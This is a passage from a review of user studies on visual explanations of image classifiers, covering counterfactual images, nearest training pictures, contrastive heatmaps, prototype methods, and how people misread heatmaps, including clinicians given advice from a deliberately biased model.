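Counterfactuals helped with legs and colour but hurt with the background. All three differences were statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests, but Sixt and colleagues had not planned these tests, so the results are weaker evidence than the overall comparison. Of the 80 people in each group, the researchers excluded 18 who saw counterfactuals, 21 who saw concepts and only 9 who saw sorted pictures. If most of those people were confused by their display, removing them made counterfactuals and concepts look better than they were.

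The advantage for colour makes sense, because a page of sorted pictures shows colour only as a tendency. If 15 of 25 Peekies are blue and 10 of 25 Stretchies are, a viewer can easily miss the difference. In a counterfactual series, a single animal changes colour as the model's answer changes, and the same shift appears in row after row.

People who saw concepts did worse than chance. About 81% of them wrongly said that the background mattered, and only 46% correctly said that the legs did, so the display misled them. One reason may be that the concepts were only weakly correlated with the network's answer (0.21 to 0.34). Another may be that a highlighted region can't show whether colour or shape matters when both belong to the same blocks.

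Heatmaps have the same limitation, and Sixt and colleagues designed their animals partly to expose it. But they did not test heatmaps, so their results can't show whether counterfactuals help people more.

### What the participants wrote

The written answers help explain these errors. Many participants expected every picture to fit a rule. One wrote that colour could not matter because there were blue animals of both kinds. Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias. Others accepted that Peekies were "more likely" to be blue despite a few exceptions. Expecting a rule without exceptions is a serious mistake when looking for spurious features, because these features often only tend to occur with a class. For example, hummingbird pictures without a feeder don't show that a classifier ignores feeders.

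The certainty labels caused a different problem. In the sorted-pictures group, 51 people used them in their reasoning, mostly by comparing the two extreme columns with the "unsure" one. But 14 people were puzzled to find animals with clearly visible leg positions in the "unsure" column, and the page didn't explain why the network was unsure about them.

When shown concepts, people expected the display to highlight the whole of a relevant feature every time. One participant looked for a highlight on just the legs and spine, but the highlight covered at least the whole animal in every picture.

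People had trouble judging whether the background mattered because the counterfactuals changed it only slightly. Of the people who saw counterfactuals, 29 wrote that the background stayed the same and called it irrelevant. Another 21 noticed a change, of whom 12 took it as a sign that the background mattered and 9 decided it was too slight to count.

To check who was right, Sixt and colleagues trained another network to measure each attribute along the series. On average, leg position changed by 0.662, shape by 0.624, colour by 0.440 and background by 0.045. The background did change, but only about a tenth as much as the colour. Viewers had no scale for judging how much change to ignore. Adding one could be an easy way to improve counterfactual displays, at least for attributes that someone has thought to measure.

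### Teaching people to recognise birds

Goyal and colleagues tested counterfactuals as teaching aids, using a method that marks regions to swap between two photographs. They taught 26 graduate students in machine learning to tell pairs of bird species apart, with nine training photographs and five test photographs per session. When students chose the wrong species during training, one group learned only that the answer was wrong, another also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, and a third saw the counterfactual regions. In the test, the students named the birds from memory.

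In a study by Goyal and colleagues, students got 71.1% right without explanations, 74.3% with Grad-CAM and 78.8% with counterfactuals. These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence. Counterfactuals' advantage was significant only at the 87% confidence level over no explanation and at the 51% level over Grad-CAM, while researchers usually require 95%. Goyal and colleagues call for further study of the comparison with heatmaps. In a smaller test, nine people with no knowledge of machine learning scored 61.7% without explanations and 72.4% with counterfactuals.

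Wang and Vasconcelos changed the experiment to rule out another way of learning. A student who sees two complete photographs can study the whole bird and ignore the marked regions. They therefore darkened everything outside the regions that their contrastive method, SCOUT, had selected. The two species were the Kentucky warbler and *Setophaga citrina*, the hooded warbler, which people can't tell apart by colour alone. Before training, every learner answered "don't know". After ten pairs of photographs, they scored as follows:

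| What learners could see | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Regions selected by SCOUT | 95% |
| The whole photographs | 77% |
| Random regions | 60% |

The middle row allows a comparison with plain examples, and SCOUT did better by 18 percentage points. But the experiment used only one pair of species, and its description doesn't include the number of participants.

Vandenhende and colleagues ran a larger version of the experiment with 155 pairs of species and 25 crowd workers. They replaced the species' names with "class A" and "class B", because learners could guess the answer from a name such as "red-headed woodpecker". With randomly chosen photographs, learners scored 80.5% with Vandenhende's part-matching method, 77.4% with SCOUT and 76.7% with the method of Goyal and colleagues. The 95% for SCOUT was therefore not typical, although the two experiments also differed in other ways, such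 as the size of the visible region.

A second test used photographs on which the paper's own method matched body parts much better than the others did. The scores were 82.1%, 62.8% and 64.3%. This is good evidence that comparing one bird's wing with another's head confuses learners. But because the photographs were selected to enlarge the difference, the test doesn't show how much matching helps on average. The experiment had no group with ordinary heatmaps and none without explanations.

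#### Why a good teacher may be a poor detector

Learning about birds from a model is a different task from learning about the model's faults. The teaching experiments assume that the model has learned something worth teaching, and they score people on whether they identify the species correctly, regardless of what the model relies on.

In the earlier example, a network recognises an albatross species by the sea behind it. Learners who saw a faithful explanation might do badly in the test because they never studied the bill, or do well because the test photographs come from the same collection and show the same sea. We couldn't tell from either score whether they had noticed anything wrong with the network. An explanation that hid the sea and highlighted the bill would teach learners a real feature of the species but conceal the network's fault.

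### Nearest training pictures

A much simpler explanation shows the training pictures that most resemble the one being classified. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared this with heatmaps in a test with 320 lay people. Participants saw a photograph with a ResNet-34's answer and its confidence, and had to decide whether the answer was correct. One group saw nothing else. Three groups also saw one type of heatmap each: Grad-CAM, Extremal Perturbation (which searches for the part of the picture that best supports the answer), or a map of the most eye-catching object, made without using the classifier. The last group also saw the three training pictures from the predicted class that were most similar to the photograph, judged by the network's internal features.

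| Explanation | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people did significantly better with the nearest pictures than with Grad-CAM. On dog breeds, they did significantly worse with either the nearest pictures or Extremal Perturbation than with confidence alone. The scores come from an artificial mix of pictures in which the network was right on a third, wrong on a third, and fooled by invisible adversarial noise on the rest. A person who rejected every answer would have scored about 67%, higher than any group scored on the dogs.

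Nguyen and colleagues also estimated the results for ordinary photographs, with easy and hard cases in their natural proportions. They compared people with an automatic rule that accepts an answer when the network's confidence is high enough. On ImageNet, the rule scored 80.8%, people shown only the confidence scored 84.8%, and people shown heatmaps scored up to 88.8%. People beat the rule by about 6 to 8 points with all three kinds of heatmap, including the kind that does not depend on the classifier. Much of the benefit may therefore come from directing people's eyes to the object, which doesn't show them what the network used. On ordinary dog photographs, only the group shown the nearest pictures (82.9%) beat the rule (81.1%).

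The nearest pictures can help people spot a mistake that a heatmap doesn't reveal. In one example, the network labelled a photograph of a bee eater "lorikeet". The heatmap covers the bird, as it would if the label were right. The mistake is obvious when the photograph is shown next to three real lorikeets, which have a blue and orange pattern that the bee eater lacks. The nearest pictures are less helpful for dogs, because they often show a breed so similar to the correct one that lay people accept the wrong answer.

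Before each question, everyone, including the confidence-only group, saw a short definition of the class and three random training pictures of it. The study therefore measures how much the nearest pictures help people who have already seen a few random ones.

The participants were asked to judge single answers, not to say what the network relied on. Nearest pictures might also help people work that out. If some training wolves stand in snow and others on grass, the invented wolf network would match a husky in snow with the snowy wolves, because its snow feature is high for both. A viewer who saw three snowy wolves might suspect that the network relies on snow. If every training wolf stood in snow, three random wolves would show the snow just as well.

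#### Examples of the right class or of its rivals

Examples can also show alternative classes. In *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019) tested two kinds of example with 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a website where people draw something and a network tries to recognise it. *Normative* examples show other people's drawings of the intended object, such as typical avocados. *Comparative* examples show similar drawings from other classes, such as pears that resemble the user's avocado.

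According to a summary by Alqaraawi and colleagues, normative examples improved people's understanding of the system and made it seem more capable. Comparative examples did not always improve people's opinion of the system, possibly because they exposed its limits. Although a product designer may prefer examples that make the system seem more capable, people searching for faults should prefer a display that exposes limits, because a higher opinion of the system would be a bad outcome if the system relied on a spurious feature.

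### Contrastive heatmaps and attention graphs

Xie and colleagues tested contrastive heatmaps on 120 students, half of them postgraduates on a machine learning course and half first-year undergraduates. Each student saw a photograph, two labels that the network tends to confuse, such as "cello" and "violin", and two unlabelled heatmaps, and had to match the heatmaps with the labels. The students first practised on examples where they guessed and then saw the answer. Random guessing in the test would give 50%.

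| Group | Ordinary heatmaps | SCOUT-style maps | CWOX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postgraduates | 45% | 57% | 83% |
| First-year students | 40% | 51% | 75% |

CWOX, the researchers' own two-stage method, was clearly best in both groups. Students also rated their certainty higher with it, at 3.6 and 3.4 out of 5, compared with 1.6 and 1.4 for ordinary heatmaps.

Ordinary heatmaps were almost certain to do poorly, because the matching task requires a visible difference and the two maps are often nearly identical. A high score also doesn't prove that people learned about the network. In one photograph, the CWOX map for "ambulance" highlights a red cross and the map for "police van" does not. Anyone who knows what an ambulance looks like could match each map to its label, even if the network ignored the cross.

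Xie and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling students to learn from the model instead of relying on their experience. But the ten pairs of labels, which ten AI researchers had chosen by vote, were familiar to everyone. A spurious feature would be a harder test, because common sense gives no reason to match snow with "wolf" rather than "husky". The practice rounds could teach that link, so a version of the study with a planted spurious feature seems feasible.

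#### Several sufficient regions

A single heatmap can also hide that a network has more than one way to reach its answer. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each photograph into 49 patches and searched for small sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the network's original confidence when everything else was covered. For 80% of ImageNet's validation photographs, ten patches or fewer were enough. On average, a photograph had about two such sets with no patch in common.

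Their *structured attention graph* starts with up to three of these sets. Below each set, it shows what remains after removing one patch, then another, with the network's confidence at every step. In the earlier example, either of two snowy corners was enough to give "wolf" its full bonus, so occlusion missed both. A graph could show each corner in a separate set.

In their main user study, 60 students saw two versions of a photograph with different parts covered and chose the one that the network would more confidently assign to the original class. Each student answered ten questions:

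| Explanation | Correct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Structured attention graph | 8.6 |
| I-GOS heatmap | 5.4 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 5.3 |

Students using heatmaps got barely more than the five correct answers expected from guessing, and they were as confident when wrong as when right. Students using graphs were more confident when right, but they also needed more time.

The comparison gives the graph an advantage, because the graph shows the network's confidence for covered versions of the same photograph used in the question. Students could also click on an option to highlight the parts of the graph that overlapped with it. In a follow-up with 40 other students, scores dropped when Shitole and colleagues removed either the clicking or everything below the starting sets. The graph without clicking still beat both heatmaps, so clicking accounts for only part of the graph's lead.

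### Which alternative, and which question?

The table groups the results by what the researchers compared each display with. The last column gives the difference in correct answers, in percentage points.

| Compared with | Display | What people had to do | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Counterfactual regions (Goyal and colleagues) | Name a bird | +7.7, not significant |
| Heatmap | Counterfactual regions (Goyal and colleagues) | Name a bird | +4.5, not significant |
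| Heatmap | Nearest pictures (Nguyen and colleagues) | Judge an answer | +3.5 on ImageNet, −3.4 on dogs |
| Heatmap | Contrastive maps (Xie and colleagues) | Match maps with labels | +38 and +35 |
| Heatmap | Attention graph (Shitole and colleagues) | Predict the effect of covering parts | +33 |
| Whole photographs | Contrastive regions (Wang and Vasconcelos) | Name a bird | +18 |
| Similar examples | Heatmaps added to the examples (Alqaraawi and colleagues) | Predict the model's answer | +5.6 |
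| Sorted pictures | Counterfactual series (Sixt and colleagues) | Identify what the model uses | +3.7, not significant |

The largest gains come from the two experiments where the question was closest to what the display showed. In one, participants matched maps that differed, and in the other, they compared covered pictures after seeing scores for covered pictures. Only one experiment in the table tested directly whether participants could tell which attributes a model used, with known right answers, and it found no significant overall gain over sorted pictures. These differences can't be used to rank the displays, because the tasks and participants also varied between experiments.

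Even Sixt and colleagues gave their participants more help than a developer would have. The form listed the five attributes, so people only had to judge each one and didn't have to think of colour themselves. The tutorial also used examples of other biases. None of the experiments in the table measured whether people could find a feature that nobody had named for them.

None of them used counterfactuals from a diffusion model either. Volunteers preferred DiG-IN's pictures to those of an older method, but they rated only how the pictures looked. The audit of skin-lesion classifiers comes closest to a test with an open question, because dermatologists described the differences in their own words. It had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether they would also have found cues such as the pink tint by looking at ordinary photographs sorted by the classifier's score.

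## How do people misread visual explanations?

Even an accurate explanation can mislead its reader. Some people take a tidy heatmap as a sign that the model's answer is right. Others see the feature they expected, draw conclusions the heatmap doesn't support, or misidentify the class it explains. Researchers have tested for each of these errors separately, mostly with people recruited online. Another experiment gave clinicians heatmaps from a deliberately biased model.

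### Taking a plausible map for a correct answer

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared Grad-CAM, BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree in 19 studies with 50 people each. BagNet is a classifier that adds up evidence from small regions of the picture, and its heatmap shows the values it adds. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare regions of the picture with *prototypes*, small patches of training pictures that the network treats as typical. ProtoPNet adds up the similarities, while ProtoTree uses them to choose a branch at each step of a decision tree.

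In the first task, participants saw a picture with one of the model's answers and its explanation, and judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers hid the class names so that people had to rely on the explanation.

| Pictures | Method | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| Birds | BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| Birds | ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
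| Birds | ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| ImageNet | Grad-CAM | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet | BagNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

On average, people accepted 60% of the wrong answers. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias and conclude that explanations lead people to trust even wrong answers. But they had no group without explanations, because the class names were hidden and such a group would have had nothing to judge. People who expect a classifier to be right more often than wrong would also accept most answers. The small gap between the two columns is stronger evidence. For BagNet on ImageNet, it was 1.6 percentage points, so the heatmaps barely helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

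In the second task, people saw explanations for four possible classes side by side and chose the class they thought was correct. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. When the model was right about a bird, people chose correctly 71.2% of the time with Grad-CAM and 45.6% with BagNet. When the model was wrong, they chose correctly 26.4% of the time with Grad-CAM and 32.0% with BagNet. The explanations therefore lost most of their value when people needed to catch a mistake.

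Participants also had to identify the class the model predicted. With BagNet, this only requires finding the map with the most red, because the model predicts the class whose map has the highest total. They answered correctly in only 50.4% of cases when the model was right about a bird and 30.0% when it was wrong. The maps for competing classes probably looked too similar, a problem that contrastive heatmaps address.

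In another version of the ImageNet studies, participants were told what each picture really showed. For pictures the model got right, participants' accuracy fell from 51.2% to 49.2% with Grad-CAM and from 38.4% to 34.8% with BagNet. Kim and colleagues suggest that knowing the class led people to favour heatmaps that cover the object neatly. This would be a serious problem in a search for spurious features, because people would prefer a map that stays on the wolf to one that correctly shows that the model relied on the snow. However, both drops are smaller than their standard errors of about 5.6 points, so they may be due to chance.

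#### An objection to the questions

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) argues that HIVE misrepresents prototype methods. HIVE sorted the prototypes by class and hid how strongly each one responded to the picture, although many such networks use these values to reach their answer. It also asked people to rate vague qualities on a fine scale, which people use differently, and to judge prototypes by bird species they may not have known.

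Davoodi and colleagues' objection to how HIVE drew the prototypes matters most for spurious features. HIVE kept the rectangles that ProtoPNet and ProtoTree draw around a matching region. If the network responds to scattered points in the background, a rectangle around them can also include the bird, and viewers will think the network used the bird. Davoodi and colleagues instead outline only the area where the response exceeds a 70% threshold.

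Kim and colleagues simplified the displays because the full explanations contain so much. ProtoPNet's full explanation of one answer has ten prototypes with their source pictures, heatmaps, scores and weights. The ProtoTree for birds has 511 decision points, and people in a pilot study found it overwhelming. HIVE's results for these two methods therefore apply to simplified displays, and might have been better or worse with the full versions. The objections specific to prototypes don't affect the results for Grad-CAM and BagNet, where people also accepted most of the wrong answers.

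In their first experiment, Davoodi and colleagues ask people which of two prototypes is better, and define a good prototype as one that shows only relevant parts of the image's subject. A prototype that correctly reveals that the model relies on the background would lose this comparison.

### Seeing the expected concept

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2018), which introduced TCAV, tested whether people could tell from heatmaps if a network relied on a photograph or on the caption written into it. The researchers added captions to photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. In some training sets the caption always named the right class, and in others it was often wrong. The researchers then tested the networks on photographs without captions. If a network's accuracy hardly fell, it must have relied on the photograph itself.

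Fifty online workers saw pictures with heatmaps and rated how important the photograph and the caption were to the network. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

In the published examples, the heatmaps highlighted the caption even when the network relied mainly on the photograph, so viewers who know that a caption can give away the answer may see what they expect. This should have been an easy case, since the caption and the object were in different places. The researchers presented TCAV as an alternative to heatmaps, but their human experiment tested only heatmaps, so it doesn't show that people read TCAV scores more accurately.

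Professional developers make related errors. Müller cites research in which people assumed that highlighted features were relevant when the model was right and irrelevant when it was wrong. Someone reasoning this way would object to the snow behind a misclassified husky but overlook the snow behind a correctly classified wolf, even though the classifier uses it in both pictures. The same research found that some developers stopped looking for faults once a few examples seemed to reveal one.

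People can easily make this error with prototypes too, because the explanation presents two patches as similar without showing in what way. In HIVE, Kim and colleagues asked people to rate the similarity of such pairs, and the ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with ProtoTree's scores. A person may match two patches by the shape of the beak when the network matched them by the sky behind it.

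### Concluding more than the explanation states

People also draw conclusions that an explanation was never meant to support. Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this with 200 people in the United Kingdom in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. Their models used measurements such as glucose and body mass index to predict whether a person was at high or low risk of disease. The models were simple enough for the researchers to guarantee that every explanation was accurate, so participants' errors could not be due to inaccurate explanations.

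Each participant saw four types of explanation: a bar chart, a two-dimensional plot, the model's structure and a counterfactual. The bar chart and the plot were clearly visual. The model's structure was a tree diagram for half of the participants and an equation with a table for the others, and the counterfactual was a sentence. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to determine whether one of the statements was true, but not the other.

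| Explanation | Correct about what it stated | Correct about what it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Bar chart of feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Plot of how two features affect the answer | 85% | about 24% |
| Counterfactual sentence | 53% | 39% |
| Structure of the model | 50% | about 27% |

The three approximate figures come from the study's regression coefficients. Guessing at random among the three answers would score 33% in the last column, so people did worse than chance for three of the four explanations. The two visual explanations that people understood best were also the ones they over-read most.

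The plot showed how the prediction would change with two of the seven features. The researchers had picked these two at random from those the model used, but many participants concluded that they were the most important. A counterfactual image that keeps the snow and changes only the animal's muzzle could similarly lead people to think that the muzzle is the most important feature.

Some of these mistakes may have come from outside knowledge. One statement about the bar chart was that a higher body mass index and more insulin would increase the predicted risk of diabetes. The chart showed only how important each feature was, not the direction of its effect. Someone who knows that obesity is linked to diabetes might still answer "true", which is reasonable as a belief about the disease, although the question was about the model. People who look at heatmaps of familiar animals can just as easily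 confuse what they know about the animal with what the model has learned.

People's confidence did not reliably show whether they had over-read an explanation. On statements that an explanation settled, people who answered correctly were more confident than those who didn't, but on statements that the bar chart or the model's structure left open, they were less confident.

This study didn't use photographs or heatmaps, so it can't show how often people read too much into them. Sixt and colleagues observed a similar problem with counterfactual images, where some viewers treated a very slight background change as meaningful.

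### Mistaking which class a map explains

A model such as CLIP can score a picture against any text, so a user can request a heatmap for an object that isn't there. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a horse and a dog, where the heatmap for "sheep" highlights the animals. A viewer who sees the heatmap without the text would naturally think it explains "dog" or "horse".

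The researchers trace this to the way the model represents words. It turns each class name into a vector of length 1, and the vectors for different classes partly point in the same direction. If $\theta$ is the angle between the vectors for "dog" and "sheep", and the heatmap method is linear in the text vector, then

$$V_{\text{sheep}} = \cos\theta\; V_{\text{dog}} + V_{\text{rest}}$$

where $V$ is the heatmap for a word and $V_{\text{rest}}$ comes from the part of "sheep" that has nothing in common with "dog". Across all pairs of ImageNet class names, $\cos\theta$ averaged 0.59 and never fell below 0.09. With a value of 0.6, the "sheep" map contains the "dog" map at 60% of its strength.

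Their remedy, OSP, removes the part of the text vector that is shared with a list of related words. With one related word, this is the same operation CASE applies to gradients.

To test the effect on people, Bilgiç and colleagues made 1,500 heatmaps from 50 photographs that each contained at least two kinds of object. They used five attribution methods, with and without OSP, and three prompts per photograph. The 200 participants did not see the prompts. For each map, they said whether the model was focusing on the first object, the second object or neither. OSP raised their accuracy, their confidence and their ratings of the maps.

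But a map that people can match with its prompt doesn't necessarily explain the model better. CLIP's score for "sheep" is also linear in the text vector, so part of that score comes from the dog. Someone investigating why CLIP labelled a dog "sheep" would need to see that part, but OSP is designed to remove it. Bilgiç and colleagues offer some evidence against this concern. When they removed or restored pixels in order of importance and scored the pictures with the original text vectors, OSP maps did about as well as the ordinary ones for one method and better for three others.

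The simplest way to guard against this error is to print the class name, and any contrast class, beside the heatmap. People could still misjudge what the map shows about that class.

### Clinicians with a biased model

The experiments described so far gave participants little reason to care about the answer. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians in the United States written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each case included the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the respiratory failure.

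The clinicians first diagnosed two cases without help, then six with advice from an AI model. The advice came from a standard model in three of the six cases and from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased in the other three. For example, one biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the clinicians to see heatmaps with the advice. Without advice, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

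| Advice | Change without heatmaps | Change with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased model by 2.3 points (95% CI −2.7 to 7.2), which was not statistically significant. They may have helped somewhat, but even a 7.2-point reduction would have left clinicians about four points worse off than with no advice.

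Chen and colleagues argue that an explanation can reveal a mistake only to someone who knows the subject. These clinicians did, but they also had to notice that the highlighted regions made no medical sense, infer that the advice was unreliable, and set it aside. The experiment measured only the final diagnosis, so it doesn't show which step they failed at. Clinicians in a real hospital would also have more time and could order further tests.

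Other medical studies in Müller's review suggest that heatmaps can cause errors as well as fail to prevent them. In one study, heatmaps improved diagnoses only when the disease was present, and they led physicians to see disease in normal images.

### When heatmaps help

Of the 68 studies in Müller's review, 47 compared showing people heatmaps with showing them no explanation. Of these, 26 found a benefit, 33 found no effect and 14 found harm. Some studies are counted more than once because they found different results under different conditions.

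How much heatmaps helped depended largely on the task. They helped most when people had to judge the model, especially to find a bias, and seldom helped when people had to classify the picture themselves. This fits Colin and colleagues' account that heatmaps show which parts of a picture a model relies on, but not which features it uses there.

Whether heatmaps helped also depended on whether the model was right. In tasks about the model, they helped mostly when its answer was wrong, because a map that highlights the wrong place can alert people to a problem. In tasks about the picture, they helped only when the model's answer was right, since a wrong model may draw people's attention to the wrong place.

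Heatmaps have helped people least on pictures that the model classifies correctly. This is a problem for anyone looking for spurious features, because such features often produce right answers. For example, a classifier that relies on snow will correctly label most wolves. In one exception from the review, some professional developers learned from heatmaps that a model could have a fault even when it classified the pictures correctly.

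Müller concludes that the choice of attribution method had surprisingly little influence. Even deliberately distorted heatmaps rarely made people perform worse. But of the 27 studies that compared versions of heatmaps, 18 found some difference. The clearest differences came from tasks in which people had to recognise what a picture showed from its highlighted fragments alone. In one of the studies closest to a search for spurious features, people had to report whether a model relied on an artefact in the data. They succeeded with Grad-CAM but performed at chance with Integrated Gradients. The choice of method may therefore matter more for finding a planted artefact than for the average task in the review.

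These counts don't show how large the effects were, and only about half of the studies reported a statistical analysis. Müller searched the literature in February 2024, so the review doesn't cover later experiments on vision-language models.

#### Does expertise protect people?

There is little evidence on how expertise matters. Only about 9% of the studies in the review involved experts in the subject, and about 6% involved experts in AI. Only one study compared levels of medical experience. In that study, experienced radiologists benefited more from detailed heatmaps than from coarse ones, while less experienced radiologists did better with ordinary colours than with red marking the presence of a fracture and blue its absence.

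Two studies tested whether knowledge of AI affects how people use heatmaps. In one, a realistic search for faults, experts relied on heatmaps more than novices did. In the other, a simple classification task, experts gained no more from heatmaps than lay people did. Experts may know how heatmaps work, but this knowledge doesn't give them the information that heatmaps leave out.

Xuan and colleagues found something similar with their health models. People with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics scored 2.74 out of 4 on what the explanations stated, compared with 2.46 for others, but they were not significantly better at recognising which questions the explanations did not answer. More education was associated with better scores on both.

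### Can a better display or training prevent these errors?

One possible remedy is to let people explore an explanation instead of just looking at it. Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, tested this with 24 people who had varying experience of machine learning and birdwatching. In sessions of about 90 minutes, each person tried heatmaps, lists of concepts and prototypes for a bird classifier. Each type came in four versions:

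- a fixed display,
- a slider that hid less important parts,
- labels that appeared when the user pointed at a part of the bird,
- menus for editing the bird and seeing how the answer and the explanation changed.

Participants found it easiest to connect regions with bird parts when they had the labels, and preferred that version to the fixed display. The version with editing menus was more demanding. It had six menus with two options each, which produced 64 possible pictures, and 12 people found it overwhelming. Most coped by changing one property at a time and then changing it back, which they did in 61 of 72 trials.

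Editing also corrected some misreadings. The fixed list of concepts confused 16 people, and six of them worked out what it meant by changing the bird and watching the bars move. This is promising because editing lets people test their beliefs, which they can't do with a fixed display. Panigrahi and colleagues recommend allowing only one change at a time, so that users can tell what each edit did.

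However, the explanations were mock-ups, and the study used ratings and interviews instead of measuring whether people understood a real model better. The menus also changed only parts of the bird, so no combination of edits would have revealed whether a classifier relied on the sea behind an albatross. The researchers warn that people might keep editing until the explanation agrees with what they already believed.

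Teaching people to read an explanation's format may not be enough. Kim and colleagues taught HIVE participants how a decision tree works before showing them ProtoTree. On a simple example, the participants answered 86.5% of the questions correctly. When they had to find the first step they disagreed with in a real ProtoTree explanation, their accuracy in judging ProtoTree's answers was 52.8%, no better than chance. They understood how a decision tree works but could not tell whether the network's comparisons of image patches made sense.

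Training could instead focus on what an explanation leaves out. Xuan and colleagues suggest stating its limits and adding other explanations to fill the gaps. For example, a heatmap could include a note that it doesn't show whether colour, shape or texture mattered. Xuan and colleagues did not test such notes, and the general warning that Adebayo and colleagues gave their participants had mixed results.

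A third approach is to prompt people to consider alternatives. HIVE's second task did this by showing explanations for four classes at once, partly to counter the tendency to accept a single answer. When the model was wrong, people still found the correct class only about a quarter to a third of the time. Showing alternatives can't help much if their heatmaps look the same. Müller notes that research on other kinds of automation has produced many ways to reduce overreliance, but that researchers still have to learn how to adapt them to heatmaps.

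### Ratings of trust and measured performance

Many papers still support a new method by asking people how much they like its explanations. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026), 65 people rated the heatmaps from a new training procedure as more sufficient and trustworthy. The procedure trains a network on adversarial examples and smooths its internal feature maps, which makes the heatmaps cleaner and more stable.

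Those ratings don't show whether people could predict the network's answers or find a fault in it. The procedure also changes the network. The smoothed network produced more attractive heatmaps but was much less accurate on ordinary pictures. On ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, it classified 66.6% of them correctly, compared with 96.3% for a normally trained network, though it resisted adversarial attacks better (13.5% against 1.6%).

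People can rate an explanation as easy to understand and still misread it. Participants in the study by Xuan and colleagues rated the bar chart and the plot as the easiest to understand, but over-read these two the most. Bilgiç and colleagues asked people how well a heatmap worked only after revealing the correct class, when even a map that had misled them could seem sensible. They also measured whether people had identified the class before it was revealed, which is better evidence of how well the heatmap worked.

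In HIVE, Kim and colleagues asked participants three times to rate how well they understood the method. The average rating was 3.7 out of 5 after the introduction, 3.8 after the task and 3.5 after they had seen their scores. Several participants said they had done worse than they expected, and none said they had done better.

Participants still valued the explanations. They wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would switch to it for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars.
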